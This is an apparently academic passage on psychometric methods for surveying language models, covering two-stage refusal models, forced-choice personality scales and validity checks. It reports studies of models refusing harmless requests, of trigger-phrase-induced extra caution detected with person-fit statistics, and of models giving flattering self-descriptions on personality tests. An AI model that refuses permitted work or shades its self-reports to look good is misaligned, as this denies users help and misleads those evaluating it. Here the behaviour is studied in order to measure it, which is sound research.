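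Psychometricians draw such a model as a tree that branches first on whether the respondent answers and then on whether it agrees. De Boeck and Partchev (2012) showed in *IRTrees* that ordinary regression software can fit many of these *item response trees* once the researcher splits each reply into sub-items. A refusal is coded 0 on the answering sub-item and left blank on the content sub-item. A disagreement is coded 1 for answering and 0 for content, and an agreement is coded 1 on both.

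Analyses of ordinary rating scales usually use a single trait to explain which category a respondent chooses, so refusing, disagreeing and agreeing would represent low, middle and high levels of that trait. According to *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (2020), most tree models instead give the respondent a separate trait at each branching point. A language model can then be scored as both reluctant to answer and strongly in favour of regulation.

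Researchers can add branches for other kinds of non-answer. In school tests, Rose, von Davier and Nagengast (2016), in *Modeling Omitted and Not-Reached Items in IRT Models*, found that skipped questions and questions the pupil never reached have different statistical properties, and built a model that treats them differently. Refusals and replies that hit the length limit also need separate treatment, because combining them would make $\xi$ a mixture of the language model's tendency to refuse and the experimenter's settings.

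### When the stages can be fitted separately

Fitting two small models is easier than fitting one large one, but it isn't always legitimate. Nobody observes $\xi$ and $\theta$, so the usual method averages over their joint distribution $f(\xi,\theta)$ among respondents. For one language model, the likelihood of all its replies is

$$L=\int\!\!\int \Big[\prod_{i}P(R_i\mid\xi)\Big]\Big[\prod_{i:\,R_i=1}P(Y_i\mid\theta)\Big]f(\xi,\theta)\,d\xi\,d\theta,$$

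where $R_i$ is 1 if the model answered item $i$ and $Y_i$ is its answer. If readiness to answer and position are independent, $f(\xi,\theta)$ is the product of two separate distributions. The whole expression then splits into a part about answering and a part about content. As long as the two parts also have no parameters in common, fitting them separately gives the same estimates as fitting them together. The same condition applies to the items if the researcher treats their difficulties as random draws.

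If a model's willingness to answer is related to the trait being measured, fitting the two stages separately can bias the content stage. For example, if language models that favour regulation are also more willing to answer, most answers to the contentious statements will come from supporters, and those statements may look easier to agree with than they are. Farewell, Long and colleagues (2017), in *Two-Part and Related Regression Models for Longitudinal Data*, describe the same problem in medicine, where a patient's chance of having any disability is related to how severe it is when present. The models they review therefore allow the random effects for presence and severity to be correlated.

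A joint model still depends on an assumption about the refused answers. Holman and Glas, in *Modelling non-ignorable missing data mechanisms with item response theory models*, developed the joint approach for tests with skipped questions. It works if skipping depends on the respondent's general tendency to skip and not on the particular answer withheld, a condition called *latent ignorability*. Pohl and Becker (2020), in *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, simulated 3,000 test-takers and 32 questions to find out what happens when that condition fails. With about 30 per cent of answers missing, the errors in estimated average ability, in logits, were:

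| What skipping depended on | Skips counted as wrong | Skips left out | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test-taker's general tendency to skip | −0.93 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| The answer itself (only wrong answers skipped) | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The joint model removed the error completely in the first case and hardly at all in the second. Leaving out the skipped questions also did well in the first case, even though the tendency to skip was strongly related to ability. Pohl and Becker found no way to tell from the data which case applied, because the joint model fitted both about equally well.

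This matters for language models because developers train them to withhold particular kinds of content. A model may well be more likely to refuse when the answer it would otherwise give is objectionable, and the joint model can't correct for that.

### Twenty statements, four numbers

Suppose a language model receives 20 statements about AI regulation, 20 times each. It answers the ten mild statements 95 per cent of the time and the ten contentious ones 20 per cent of the time.

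| Statements | Calls | Valid answers | Answers supporting regulation | Support among valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten mild | 200 | 190 | 95 | 50% |
| Ten contentious | 200 | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| All twenty | 400 | 230 | 131 | 57% |

Pooling all the valid answers gives 57 per cent support. The contentious statements make up half the survey but supply only 17 per cent of the answers, so they barely affect the result. Giving every statement equal weight raises support to 70 per cent, the average of 50 and 90.

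The pooled figure depends on how often the model refuses each statement as well as on the attitudes it expresses. If an update made the model answer the contentious statements 95 per cent of the time and changed nothing else, the pooled figure would rise from 57 to 70 per cent. A researcher tracking that figure would report growing support for regulation, although the balance of the model's answers to each statement had not changed.

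The equal-weight figure avoids this problem, but it estimates the model's support across all 400 calls only if, on each statement, the refused calls would have shown the same rate of support as the answered ones. Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal (2022), in *Ignoring Non-ignorable Missingness*, discuss when missing answers can safely be ignored by analysing the data within known groups, which here are the statements. The 160 refused calls on contentious statements might not meet this condition. If every refused call would otherwise have opposed regulation, the model's support over all 400 calls would be 33 per cent. If every refused call would have supported it, the figure would be 75 per cent.

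A two-stage model gives answer rates of 95 and 20 per cent, and rates of support among the answers of 50 and 90 per cent. All four numbers would be the same whichever of those accounts of the refusals was true. They still describe default behaviour better than 57 or 70 per cent does, because they show how often a user would get each response. Someone who raised a contentious statement 100 times would get about 80 refusals, 18 answers in favour of regulation and two against.

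### Six models and 105 political statements

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, applied a two-stage model to American politics. They wrote 105 statements on subjects such as taxation, abortion and gun control. They tested two standard chat models, ChatGPT 3.5 and the small Llama 3.2 1B, along with a liberal and a conservative version of each that they had trained on at most a few dozen example answers. Each of the six models gave 105 open-ended replies to each statement. Another model, Mistral Small, sorted the replies into "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree", "strongly disagree" and "prefer not to answer".

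The answering stage was a two-parameter model of whether a reply fell into the last category. The content stage was a *generalised partial credit model*, which handles ordered options by comparing neighbours. If $b_k$ is the step between option $k-1$ and option $k$, and $a$ is the item's discrimination, then

$$\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)}=e^{a(\theta-b_k)}.$$

If a statement has a discrimination of 1 and its step from "disagree" to "agree" is at 0.5, a language model at 1.5 would choose "agree" about 2.7 times as often as "disagree". Each statement has its own steps, so the distance from "agree" to "strongly agree" can be large for one statement and small for another.

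The rates of non-answers were:

| Version | ChatGPT 3.5 | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.55% | 55.02% |
| Trained to be liberal | 0.42% | 3.54% |
| Trained to be conservative | 1.66% | 12.56% |

Wachter and colleagues conclude that standard chat models mostly avoid political questions and are much less biased than earlier studies had claimed. They are right that a forced choice hides this avoidance, as Röttger and colleagues' experiment had already suggested. But a model that rarely takes a side can still have a lean, and the data support the claim that these models rarely take sides much better than the claim that they have no lean.

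The content stage has little data for a model that rarely answers. ChatGPT 3.5 produced 11,025 replies, but only about 820 contained an answer. That is under 2 per cent of all the answers from the six models, and about eight answers for each run through the 105 statements. These answers also come from the statements that ChatGPT was most likely to answer, which may be the least divisive. Llama gave about 4,960 answers, so the estimate of its position is based on more evidence.

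The standard models' scores fell between those of the liberal and conservative versions, which Wachter and colleagues interpreted as balance. However, these specially trained versions set the ends of the scale, so a model could lean clearly to the left and still score between them. A score anywhere in that range is compatible with Rozado's finding that chat models score left of centre. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their tool measures bias only relative to the reference models.

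A model can refuse often and still have an obvious slant, for example if it approves of liberal statements and declines to discuss conservative ones. The printed scoring code classes 53 of the statements as left-leaning and 52 as right-leaning, so comparing refusal rates between the two groups would be a simple check for this. The code needs some revision first, because it counts agreement that migrants "should be grateful" as left-leaning and agreement that government should give everyone similar economic opportunities as right-leaning.

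The way replies were classified may also have hidden some leanings. There was no category for balanced replies, so Mistral presumably put most of them under "prefer not to answer". Röttger and colleagues found that a reply that picks no option may still argue for one side. Such replies from ChatGPT would count as avoidance here even if they all favoured the same side.

Wachter and colleagues counted 105 repeats of each of six models as 630 respondents, following a rule that a study should have at least five times as many respondents as items. But repeats of one model are not extra respondents, so the sample is six models from two families, and the item estimates depend on the differences between them. In the answering stage, the main contrast is between standard models and versions trained to take sides. A statement gets a high discrimination if the standard models avoid it and the trained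 versions don't, which may be a poor guide to how well it would separate six other models.

The study also illustrates why a low correlation alone does not justify fitting the stages separately. Its liberal and conservative versions are at opposite ends of the political scale and answer almost everything, while the standard models are between them and often refuse. Refusal could therefore have almost no linear correlation with left-right position, even though the two are closely related. The usual joint model assumes that the traits follow a bivariate normal distribution, so it would also fail to capture this relationship.

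The equations as printed can't be right. Both have the form

$$\frac{e^{x}}{1-e^{x}},$$

with a minus sign where the logistic function has a plus. When $x$ is 1, the correct formula gives a probability of 0.73 and the printed one gives −1.58. The equation for the content stage has a second error. It gives the probability of reaching the next option among replies that got at least as far as the current one, as in a response tree, whereas a partial credit model compares only the two neighbouring options. Wachter and colleagues fitted both stages with mirt, a standard statistical package, so the errors are probably confined to the write-up.

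### An association test with almost no refusals

Two-stage modelling matters less when nearly every call yields an answer, as in Cohen and Kincaid (2026), *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how much harder people find it to sort words when the categories are paired against a stereotype. In their version, a language model saw a word such as "salary" and chose between two pairs of categories. The pairs were male with career and female with family in the stereotypical condition, and female with career and male with family in the other. The correct choice for "salary" is whichever pair contains "career", so the gender in that pair should make no difference.

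Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each sorted 80 words in both conditions on gender and career, and another 80 on gender and science. This made 960 trials. The answering stage modelled whether the reply was a valid A or B, and the content stage modelled whether a valid choice was correct. Cohen and Kincaid call the drop in correct choices from the stereotypical condition to the other one *interference*:

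| Model | Gender and career (95% interval) | Gender and science (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.086 (0.026 to 0.173) | 0.020 (0.003 to 0.057) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.017 (0.002 to 0.049) | 0.002 (−0.002 to 0.011) |
| GPT-5 | 0.004 (−0.003 to 0.017) | 0.001 (−0.003 to 0.007) |

Claude was nearly nine percentage points less likely to sort a word correctly when the pairs went against the stereotype. When Cohen and Kincaid shuffled the labels of the two conditions, the estimate fell to about 0.004, so the difference is unlikely to be an accident of which words they used.

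The estimated rate of valid answers was above 98 per cent for every model on both subjects and did not differ credibly between the two conditions. If 2 per cent of a model's replies on one subject were invalid and all fell in one condition, they would make up 4 per cent of that condition's replies. Counting them as errors would change the difference between conditions by at most four percentage points, less than half of Claude's effect on gender and career. Invalid replies could matter more for the smaller effects of 0.020 and 0.017, but only if they were spread unevenly between the conditions. The answering stage was therefore a useful check but changed the findings little.

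It did show that some words were much more likely than others to cause an invalid reply. The standard deviation between words was 2.01 logits. If an average word gets a valid answer 99 per cent of the time, a word one standard deviation below average gets one about 93 per cent of the time. With the same variation between items, a survey on a more sensitive subject could lose most of the answers to some questions and almost none to others.

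The two stages again had separate random effects for the words, which assumes that a word's tendency to cause refusals is unrelated to its tendency to cause errors. There were so few refusals that a violation of this assumption could have distorted the results only slightly. The test used only one prompt format, and the finding concerns the sorting of single words. Cohen and Kincaid do not interpret this finding as evidence of an attitude, or GPT-5's near-zero result as proof of fairness.

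### Refusal strictness in eight safety tests

The answering stage gives each model a number for its readiness to answer. Calling that number a trait implies that it would predict refusals on other questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest relevant study, covering 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. The researchers fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark, which gave each language model up to eight scores. They then applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few dimensions that underlie many correlated scores, to the scores of the 134 models with complete results.

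Three factors, which the researchers named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, accounted for 77 per cent of the variance between models' scores. Refusal strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of 0.01, so how readily a model refused was almost no use in predicting its truthfulness score.

The evidence for refusal strictness resembles the evidence from reverse-keyed items. Models score higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench when they refuse harmful requests, and their scores on the two correlated at 0.89. They score higher on OR-Bench-Hard when they answer harmless requests that look harmful, and these scores correlated with the other two at −0.67 to −0.77. The negative correlations suggest that models differ in how readily they refuse, whether or not the request is harmful. If the models differed only in how well they do on safety tests generally, all the correlations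 should be positive. Averaging the three scores would hide differences in strictness, because strictness raises two of the scores and lowers the third.

But the same analysis contains evidence against a single refusal trait. Two other refusal tests, AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer, belonged mainly to factors other than strictness. AdvBench fell under contextual harm, which correlated with strictness at 0.65. Do-Not-Answer fell under truthfulness, as did TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

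The scoring may explain part of this grouping. Language models judged the replies in all four tests in the refusal strictness factor. A string-matching program scored both tests in the contextual harm factor. The two tests in the truthfulness factor used a trained classifier and an automatic measure of text similarity. Tests with similar scoring methods can share errors, for instance if string matching misses refusals that some models word unusually. Rescoring all eight tests with the same judge would show whether the three factors still appear. The number of factors is also uncertain, because some criteria favoured two and others three, although all of them ruled out a single factor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their factor names are "not necessarily validated constructs".

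Another collection of tests gave a different picture of needless refusals. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the American research institute Ai2, analysed how 100 open models, all released by March 2025, answered more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. Harmful requests in the WildJailbreak benchmark were mostly related to safety, but its harmless requests were more closely related to reasoning. XSTest, about half of which tests for needless refusals, was related about equally to both dimensions.

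One explanation is that a model has to understand a request to see that it is harmless. A model that reacts only to the word "kill" may refuse the software question "How do I kill a Python process?" The refusal would then come from poor comprehension, not strictness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no tests of general reasoning, so their analysis could not have separated the two. Ai2 notes that the dimensions depend on which benchmarks are analysed.

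Instructions can also change a model's strictness considerably. In another part of their study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied to every HarmBench request, the median model's strictness score rose by 1.69 logits. For an item of average discrimination, taken here as 1, that would raise the chance of refusal from 50 to 84 per cent.

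When the extra caution applied only to one category of harm or only after a trigger phrase, the score rose by at most about 0.35 logits. A single strictness score would therefore barely change for a model that had become very cautious about one subject. A *person-fit statistic*, which measures how unlikely a pattern of answers is for a respondent with a given score, flagged 90 per cent of the runs with caution about one category and 97 per cent of those with a trigger phrase, but also 10 per cent of ordinary models. In a survey with enough items, the same statistic could help find models whose refusals are concentrated on a few unexpected topics.

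### How far refusal is a trait

Refusals can still reflect a trait even though, as noted earlier, refusal rates change with the instrument. Pupils also get fewer answers right on harder tests, and this doesn't show that they have no ability. If an instrument provokes more refusals from every language model, a two-stage model can describe this by giving the instrument a higher $d$. A stronger objection to a trait would be that the language models' ranking by refusal rate changes from one instrument to another.

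A refusal rate near zero provides little evidence about whether a question format affects a model's tendency to refuse. In Hung's study of AI preferences, Claude Opus 4.8's refusal rate was at least 2.8 logits higher on the exchange-rate questions than on the others. An effect of 2.8 logits would raise the refusal rate of a model that normally refuses one call in 1,000 to about 1.6 per cent. So the fact that GPT-5.6 Sol never refused in Hung's study doesn't show that it responds to the format differently from Claude.

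The available comparisons partly support a stable order of models by how often they refuse. A Claude model refused most often in both Hung's study and Wightman and colleagues' survey of European attitudes, while the GPT models in those studies refused much less. In Cohen and Kincaid's association test, however, GPT-5 gave slightly fewer valid answers than Claude Sonnet 4. This reversal is weak evidence against a stable order, because the studies used different versions of the models and the association test counted malformed replies together with refusals. One version of Mistral Medium 3.5 is a clearer exception, because its refusals in the European survey were not concentrated on the questions that other models avoided. A ranking of questions by how much they discourage answers would therefore predict its refusals poorly.

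Researchers can therefore reasonably treat refusal as a trait within one class of requests, such as plainly harmful ones, if several tests with different scoring methods rank the models similarly. None of the eight safety benchmarks surveyed political opinions or personality, so a high score for refusal strictness does not show that a model will decline to rate a statement about licences for AI models.

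A survey can test whether the trait extends further by adding two terms to the answering stage:

$$P(\text{answers})=\sigma(\xi_j-d_i-\gamma_f-\lambda_{jf}).$$

$\gamma_f$ is the extra reluctance that format $f$ causes in all models, and $\lambda_{jf}$ is the additional reluctance it causes in model $j$ alone. If the differences in $\xi_j$ are large and the values of $\lambda_{jf}$ are small, a model's refusals in one format will predict its refusals in another. If $\lambda_{jf}$ dominates, each refusal rate describes only one model in one format. Estimating these terms requires giving several models the same statements in several formats. The invented survey has one model and one format, so it can't separate them, and its group should report the refusal rate for each statement without claiming anything about how cautious the model is in general.

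## Reducing flattering self-description with matched forced choices

A model that answers every question may still choose the answers that make it look good over the ones that fit best, which psychologists call *socially desirable responding*. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) reports this in GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM 2. As the number of personality questions in one prompt grew, GPT-4's answers moved towards the socially desirable end of each Big Five trait. Its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02, a drop of 1.10 standard deviations of human scores. Telling the models that they were taking a personality test had a similar effect, even with a single question. The larger and newer models shifted more.

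Reversed items can't detect flattering self-description. Suppose a model that presents itself as kind answers 5 to "I help others" and 1 to "I am cold". The formulas for separating trait from response bias give it a trait estimate of 5 and a bias of 0, the same as for a respondent that really is kind. Flattery moves the answers to forward and reversed items in opposite directions, just as a trait does, so a balanced scale counts all of it as trait.

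### Pairs without a flattering answer

The usual remedy is to pair statements that are equally flattering but measure different traits, as in this invented example:

> Which statement describes you better?
> A: I finish what I start.
> B: I comfort people who are upset.

Statement A measures conscientiousness and statement B measures agreeableness. On a rating scale, a model can agree strongly with both. In a forced choice it has to pick one, and if the two are equally flattering, wanting to look good gives it no reason to prefer either. A general tendency to agree can't affect the scores either, because no respondent can endorse both statements. The format seems to work in people. *When perceptions of social desirability differ* (Kleinbub and Seitz, 2026) cites several meta-analyses in which forced-choice tests did well at preventing faking.

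### Why counting choices cannot rank respondents

The obvious way to score such a test is to give a trait one point whenever the respondent picks its statement. Suppose a test has 30 pairs, ten for each combination of three traits, and two respondents always pick the statement for their stronger trait. Their true levels, in standard deviations from the average, and their points are:

| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion |
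|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent's true level | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second respondent's true level | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Points, for both respondents | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The first respondent is two standard deviations higher than the second on every trait, but both get the same points. Everyone's points add up to 30, so no one can score high on all three traits. Scores with a constant sum are called *ipsative*. They show which of a respondent's traits is strongest, but not whether that trait is stronger than another respondent's.

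The constant sum also distorts correlations, as Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, explain. A total that never changes has a variance of zero. If $k$ trait scores have equal variances and an average correlation of $r$, this means that

$$k+k(k-1)r=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r=-\frac{1}{k-1}.$$

With three traits, the average correlation is −0.5 regardless of how the traits are actually related. The covariances of the traits' point totals with any outside measure must also sum to zero. If a model's agreeableness points rise with its helpfulness to users, its points for at least one other trait must fall as helpfulness rises.

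### Recovering scores from the difference between two utilities

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares replace counting with a *Thurstonian item response model*. It uses the same theory of choice as Mazeika and colleagues' analysis of AI preferences: each statement has a utility, here how well it seems to fit the respondent, and the respondent picks the statement with the higher utility. The new part is that the utility of statement $i$ depends on the trait it measures, $\theta_a$:

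$$t_i=\mu_i+\lambda_i\theta_a+\varepsilon_i.$$

The mean $\mu_i$ is the statement's general appeal, the loading $\lambda_i$ is the effect of the trait, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random variation with variance $\psi_i^2$. The probability of choosing statement $i$ over statement $k$, which measures trait $b$, is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_k+\lambda_i\theta_a-\lambda_k\theta_b}{\sqrt{\psi_i^2+\psi_k^2}}\right).$$

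Suppose the two statements in the invented pair have the same appeal, and all loadings and variances are 1. Both respondents in the table are 1 higher in agreeableness than in conscientiousness, so each chooses the comforting statement 76 per cent of the time. More pairs like this would not distinguish the two respondents.

If "I leave jobs unfinished", which has a loading of −1, replaces "I finish what I start", the choice depends on the sum of the two traits. The sum is 3 for the first respondent, who chooses the comforting statement 98 per cent of the time, and −1 for the second, who chooses it 24 per cent of the time. Using both kinds of pair provides information about sums as well as differences, so the statistical model can estimate the level of each trait. Unequal loadings also provide some information about levels.

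In a *graded* forced choice, the respondent also indicates how strongly it prefers one statement, for example from 1 (the left one is much more accurate) to 7 (the right one is much more accurate). Ordered thresholds $\kappa$ then divide the range of possible differences into seven answers. If $\delta$ is the expected utility of the right statement minus that of the left, divided by $\sqrt{2}$, the probability of an answer of $k$ or higher is

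$$P(Y\geq k)=\sigma(\delta-\kappa_{k-1}).$$

If $\delta$ is 1 and the thresholds for reaching 5, 6 and 7 are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, the respondent has a 62 per cent chance of answering 5 or higher, a 38 per cent chance of answering 6 or higher, and a 12 per cent chance of answering 7. Its chance of answering exactly 6 is therefore about 26 per cent.

The same formula works for ordinary rating scales if $a\theta$, the discrimination of a single statement times the trait it measures, replaces $\delta$. This gives the *graded response model*, which Samejima published in 1969. Unlike the partial credit model, it describes the probability of choosing a given option or any higher one.

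### Nine models told to make a good impression

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) used these methods to compare the two formats in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. They tested three sizes each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, by Li, Shi and colleagues, had earlier compared the formats on six models. Okada and colleagues note that it found forced choices less sensitive to temperature than rating scales and better at telling models apart, but that forced choices still allow flattering self-description unless the statements are carefully matched.

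To match statements by desirability, Okada and colleagues started with 98 from a public Big Five inventory. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable each one was for an adult, on a scale from 1 to 9, 30 times each. An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs that combined different traits, used each trait 12 times and kept the ratings within each pair as close as possible. The largest gap was 0.18 points and the average was 0.03. One pair is "Get chores done right away" and "Make friends easily", both rated 8.07.

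Okada and colleagues had each model play 50 invented people. They drew a Big Five profile for each person and turned it into five sentences of adjectives, with qualifiers such as "extremely" or "a bit". The model then answered as that person under two instructions, one to be honest and the other to "give a really good impression". Under each instruction, the model rated the 60 statements one at a time on a seven-point scale and also compared them in their 30 pairs.

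To measure distortion, Okada and colleagues took the change in each trait score from the honest to the flattering instruction, averaged it over the 50 people, and divided by the standard deviation of those changes. They reversed the sign for neuroticism so that a positive number always meant a more flattering score.

With rating scales, all 45 combinations of model and trait showed a statistically significant shift in the flattering direction. Most models' overall shifts were above 0.5, the level at which Okada and colleagues advise against using the scores. With matched pairs, only four of the 45 shifts were significant, and the overall shifts typically fell below 0.5. The models that had shifted most on the rating scales improved most, but some still shifted noticeably.

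The other 41 shifts may not have been close to zero, because with 50 people and a correction for the number of tests, a shift has to reach about 0.5 to count as significant. Noisier scores also make the shifts smaller, because they increase the standard deviation that each shift is divided by. Thirty comparisons give less information than 60 ratings, so some of the improvement may reflect less precise measurement.

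Okada and colleagues also checked whether the scores matched the assigned profiles, since random answers would show no shift either. Under the honest instruction, rating scales usually recovered the profiles better than matched pairs did. With matched pairs, the correlation between assigned and estimated traits was still at least 0.50 for most models. A correlation of 0.50 means that the assigned profile explains only a quarter of the variance in the scores, although the pairs were at a disadvantage because they provided fewer answers than the rating scales. Okada and colleagues therefore recommend rating scales for recovering an assigned persona under honest conditions, and matched pairs when conditions encourage flattering self-description.

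The published comparison of recovery does not cover the flattering instruction, which the pairs are meant for. An average shift of zero could hide large changes if some scores rose and others fell. Correlating the scores under the flattering instruction with the assigned profiles would show whether this happened.

### Equal desirability and the loss of overall level

Matching statements on desirability removes the pairs that are best for measuring a respondent's overall level. "I leave jobs unfinished" helped separate the two respondents in the earlier example, but it is less flattering than "I comfort people who are upset", so matching rules out pairing them. Bürkner, Schulte and Holling (2019), in *On the Statistical and Practical Limitations of Thurstonian IRT Models*, argue that statements can't be both equally desirable and keyed in opposite directions.

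They simulated 2,000 people who ranked statements in blocks of three. With five traits that correlated at 0.3, strong loadings and nine blocks per trait, score reliability was 0.90 when blocks mixed positively and negatively keyed statements and 0.56 when they did not. Unmixed blocks also made the estimated correlations between traits too low by an average of 0.44, so a true correlation of 0.3 appeared as about −0.14. The scores from these blocks were still partly ipsative despite the better statistical model. Unmixed blocks gave accurate scores in a test of 30 traits, but the Big Five inventory has only five.

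Okada and colleagues required at least 40 per cent of their pairs to combine a positively keyed statement with a negatively keyed one, and 12 of the 30 do. But all 12 involve neuroticism, the only one of the five traits that people prefer to have less of. If we replace neuroticism with its opposite, emotional stability, both statements in every pair are keyed in the same direction. The pairs therefore have the weakness that Bürkner and colleagues describe.

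If the flattering instruction raises all five desirable traits by similar amounts, most of the change cancels out within the pairs. Matching is meant to do this, but it would also cancel out a real difference in the overall level of these traits. A small shift therefore shows only that flattery has little effect on the scores, not that the model has stopped flattering itself.

The recovery results don't show whether the pairs measure a person's overall trait level. Okada and colleagues gave the invented people traits that correlate as they do in real people, with an average correlation of 0.31 once neuroticism is reversed. With these correlations, a test that perfectly measured how each person's traits compare with one another, but nothing about their overall level, would still produce scores that correlate at about 0.74 with the true traits.

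Graded answers may help somewhat. Lingel, Bürkner and colleagues (2025) describe the expectation that graded answers will give more reliable and less ipsative scores than simple choices. But when two statements have equal loadings, raising both traits by the same amount leaves $\delta$ unchanged, so a finer answer scale can't reveal the increase.

### Testing the match

Matching works only if the model being tested would rate the matched statements as equally desirable. GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings had a correlation of 0.993, but seven of the nine tested models did not rate the statements. Okada and colleagues also compared the two raters with people and found correlations of 0.95, but they used 100 single adjectives rather than the inventory's statements. Some statements also reached the top of the rating scale. "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" both averaged 9.00,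 so the scale could not measure any difference in desirability between them.

Desirability can also change with the situation. Bürkner and colleagues note that talkativeness may be more attractive in a salesperson than in an auditor, and that the other statement in a block can change how desirable a statement seems. Desirability ratings for a typical adult may therefore be wrong for a model describing itself as an AI assistant. Researchers can test the match by telling the model to make a good impression, without giving it a persona. If it consistently chooses the same statement in a pair, whichever comes first, the pair is probably not matched for that model.

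Using both orders matters because an option's position can also affect whether a model chooses it. In *PerSo* (2026), a study of persuasion, 12 of 15 models chose the first of two options between 45 and 58 per cent of the time, but Gemma-27B and two DeepSeek models chose the second 60 to 65.5 per cent of the time. Matching could increase this effect, since position has the most influence when a model has little other reason to prefer an option, as seen in the investment choices described earlier.

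Position bias can have only a small effect on final scores. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeats seven political science studies, reports that reversing the order changed the winner in about 9 per cent of pairs, while repeating identical requests changed it in 1.4 per cent. Scores from the two orders still correlated at 0.982 overall. Okada and colleagues randomly placed the statements on the left or right, which keeps position bias from systematically favouring one trait but leaves it as noise in individual answers.

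Okada and colleagues did not publish how many replies were unusable at first, so it is unknown whether matched pairs increased refusals in their study. The program sent each unusable reply back with the same prompt up to three more times, after which every request had a valid answer. Some pairs seem likely to provoke refusals, such as the choice between "Cut others to pieces" and "Dislike myself" as the more accurate description.

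A model can also avoid choosing by answering 4, "About the same", which counts as a valid answer. The layout of the options may affect such avoidance. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that moving the answer options switched 7.8 per cent of items in a social-bias test between an answer and an abstention. Studies of matched pairs should therefore also report the share of 4s.

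A model that answered 4 to every pair would show no shift between instructions, but its answers would also reveal no trait. The invented people guard against mistaking this lack of shift for accurate measurement, because their profiles are known. A model in its default state has no assigned profile to recover. Its answers may also be flattering under the honest instruction, and the shift would then understate the total distortion.

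Matching also leaves the questions themselves unchanged. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* criticizes forced-choice tests that still use constructs designed for people.

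## Checking survey scores against behaviour and other evidence

Matched pairs can make a score less flattering, but the score may still measure nothing outside the questionnaire. A researcher who concludes that a model is agreeable or supports AI regulation needs several kinds of evidence. The items have to make sense for a chat model, and "I like to go to parties" does not. Answers to items about the same construct have to correlate in the expected pattern. The score has to agree with other measures of that construct more than with measures of different ones. It also has to predict behaviour, such as what the model writes when a user asks for advice on a licensing law.

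Researchers usually use *factor analysis* to test whether the answers form the expected pattern. In its simplest form, it assumes that each standardised answer is $x_i=\lambda_i f+\varepsilon_i$. The factor $f$ is an unobserved quantity on which respondents differ, the loading $\lambda_i$ is the strength of its effect on item $i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything specific to that item. Two items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on the same factor should correlate at 0.56, while items on two unrelated factors should not correlate. Software searches for the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations, and the researcher decides how many factors to allow and what to call them. People's answers to Big Five inventories usually produce five factors, with most items loading mainly on their own trait. With language models, the result also depends on what counts as a respondent, because correlations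 across 200 models can differ completely from correlations across 200 personas played by one model.

### Personality scores across 1,250 prompts

The best case for valid personality scores comes from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). They later extended the work to models such as GPT-4o and published a peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025. They gave 18 models a 300-item Big Five inventory, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and 11 tests of related constructs, such as aggression and creativity.

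A model in its default state gives only one set of scores, so the researchers varied the prompt. They combined 50 short biographies, containing details such as "I like to remodel homes", with five introductions to the items and five ways of presenting the answer scale. The model completed every questionnaire under each of the resulting 1,250 prompts, and each prompt counted as one simulated respondent. For each item, the researchers recorded the option to which the model gave the highest probability.

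In the larger instruction-tuned models, the two inventories' scores for the same trait correlated strongly, averaging 0.90 in both GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, an older Google model. In the base versions of Llama 2, the correlation was about zero. The larger models' scores also related to the other tests much as people's scores do. In Flan-PaLM 540B, for example, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement.

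The evidence that the scores separate one trait from another was weaker. Serapio-García and colleagues wanted correlations between scores for the same trait to exceed those between different traits by at least 0.40 on average, and only five of the 18 models met this criterion. GPT-4o's margin was 0.48, but its scores for different traits still correlated at 0.42 on average, ignoring the sign. The prompt format may also have contributed to the agreement between inventories. Each biography appeared with 25 combinations of introduction and answer scale, and any combination that raised a trait score on both inventories would raise the correlation between them.

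To check the scores against behaviour, the researchers had four models write social media posts. This time the prompts set one trait at a time to one of nine levels, with phrases such as "extremely talkative". An automated tool then estimated personality from the posts. The correlation between these estimates and the questionnaire scores averaged 0.67, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

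This is good evidence that a questionnaire can detect a character assigned by a prompt, and that the same prompt changes the model's writing. It is much weaker evidence that a model has a personality of its own, because the prompt can produce the whole correlation between questionnaire scores and posts. If the scores correlate at 0.9 with the trait level requested in the prompt, and the posts correlate with that level at 0.75, the scores and posts will correlate at about 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.68, even if they have nothing else in common. The reported correlations with the requested level were roughly this large. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the prompts ranged from extremely low to extremely high levels of each trait, and a wider range makes a correlation larger.

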